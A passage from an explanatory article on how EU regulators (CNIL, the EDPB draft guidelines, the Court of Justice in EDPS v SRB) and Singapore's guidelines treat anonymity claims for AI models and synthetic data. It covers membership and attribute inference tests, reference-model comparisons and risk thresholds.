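CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and then trying harder ones. In another example, a hospital fine-tunes a language model on medical reports, and simple queries extract personal data from the web corpus used for pretraining. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are equally exposed, or run harder attacks to find out. Models usually leak more of their fine-tuning data than their pretraining data, so a hospital that stops should not assume that the reports are safer than the web data.

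Even if a model is not anonymous, its developer may be able to build a system on it whose use falls outside the GDPR, for example by restricting access and filtering output. In that case, CNIL requires attack tests on the whole system. These should include attribute tests, because a filter that removes email addresses would not stop the system from describing Ana's illness.

If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours, and CNIL may order the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. A developer who tested thoroughly and could not have foreseen the attack is not necessarily at fault.

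### Anonymous to whom?

In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about comments that an EU banking agency had passed to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The EDPB takes the ruling to mean that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people concerned. The organisation that collected the data still has its duties. The agency could identify the commenters, so it should have told them who would receive their data, whether or not the consultancy could identify them.

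A test result therefore applies only to the adversary the testers simulated. The clinic can reasonably leave Ana's employer out of the analysis if it gives its synthetic table to one secure research institute, but not if it publishes the table. The draft also warns that a contract forbidding re-identification is not the same as a legal prohibition, and that AI agents are likely to make attacks cheaper.

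Membership can decide the outcome. In one of the draft's examples, a research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows those details about a patient and that the patient is in the table could link the table to other data about them. The institute argues that nobody likely to obtain the table knows which patients are in it, and that the table doesn't reveal this. A successful membership test would refute that argument.

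In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR by adding three sentences to the definition of personal data, as Millendorf explains in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the member states deleted the change in their compromise text of May 2026. The position they agreed in October keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, which could revive the proposal. For now, the existing definition and the Court's interpretation of it still apply.

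### A non-member baseline in the draft guidelines

The EDPB's draft guidelines are to replace the 2014 opinion once they are final (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, so the wording may still change. The draft renames the criteria No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference, and corrects the third much as the synthetic-data panel would.

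Under the EDPB's draft, an inference counts only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and relies on the data being tested instead of general knowledge. If someone reads that green is a popular colour and concludes that Connor likes green, the conclusion is about Connor, but the original statement is still anonymous.

The draft offers three ways to tell the difference. The tester can trace how the adversary reached the conclusion. If that is impossible, the tester can produce the data twice, with and without the person's records, and see whether the inference works equally well both times. If the original data no longer exist, the tester can show that general knowledge would have been enough to reach the conclusion, which creates a presumption that others can rebut.

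The second way is a reference-model test. It agrees with the panel's R6 and R7, but applying it to AI models raises two difficulties. First, retraining changes a model's output even when the data stay the same, so a difference between one pair of models could be due to chance rather than leakage. Second, the draft removes everything about the person, however many rows it spans. In a web corpus that would include other people's pages about Ana, so a guarantee for single sequences, like VaultGemma's, would not be enough.

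Under the draft, even an attack that succeeds against only one person counts, as long as the adversary has reason to trust the result. In its example, someone infers salaries from a staff dataset and gets one right with reasonable precision, but cannot tell which one, so the EDPB doesn't count the attack. This is another reason for testers to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate as well as the AUC.

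The draft explicitly includes membership inference, with the example of a dataset that reveals that Alex belongs to a rowing club. It also discusses AI models and synthetic data under inference, where the adversary supplies facts about a person and elicits new ones, which is essentially an attribute test. The EDPB's earlier opinion justifies this focus on the grounds that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate or link directly. So the regulators have moved towards the panel's position on what to measure, but they still require checks for copied records and names.

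People outside the training data get some protection when someone makes a prediction about them. In another of the draft's examples, a bank uses anonymous loan records to predict that a new applicant will default. The records can remain anonymous, but the prediction is personal data about the applicant. So if an employer uses the clinic's model to guess that an employee who never attended the clinic has HIV, the GDPR can apply to what he does with the guess. Pilgram and colleagues leave such harms to a broader ethical framework, but the law covers some of them.

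### Singapore and the missing threshold

None of these European documents defines "insignificant" numerically. Singapore's guidelines on synthetic data give numbers, but Pilgram and colleagues report that these are precedents from identity disclosure that, according to the guidelines, may not apply directly.

However, the numbers measure different things. Suppose a rule for anonymised tables requires at least 11 people to share each combination of quasi-identifiers. This limits the chance of a correct match to 1/11, or about 0.09. Now suppose a clinic applies 0.09 as the limit for Anonymeter's inference risk. The risk would be exactly 0.09 even if an adversary guessed an attribute correctly for 81.8% of members, as long as the adversary also guessed it correctly for 80% of non-members. An AUC of 0.09 would mean that the attack did far worse than random guessing.

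The synthetic-data panel set no thresholds either, so a clinic that wants to call its synthetic data anonymous has to choose its own limits and defend them to a regulator. Those limits have to take into account who might obtain the data and what they already know.
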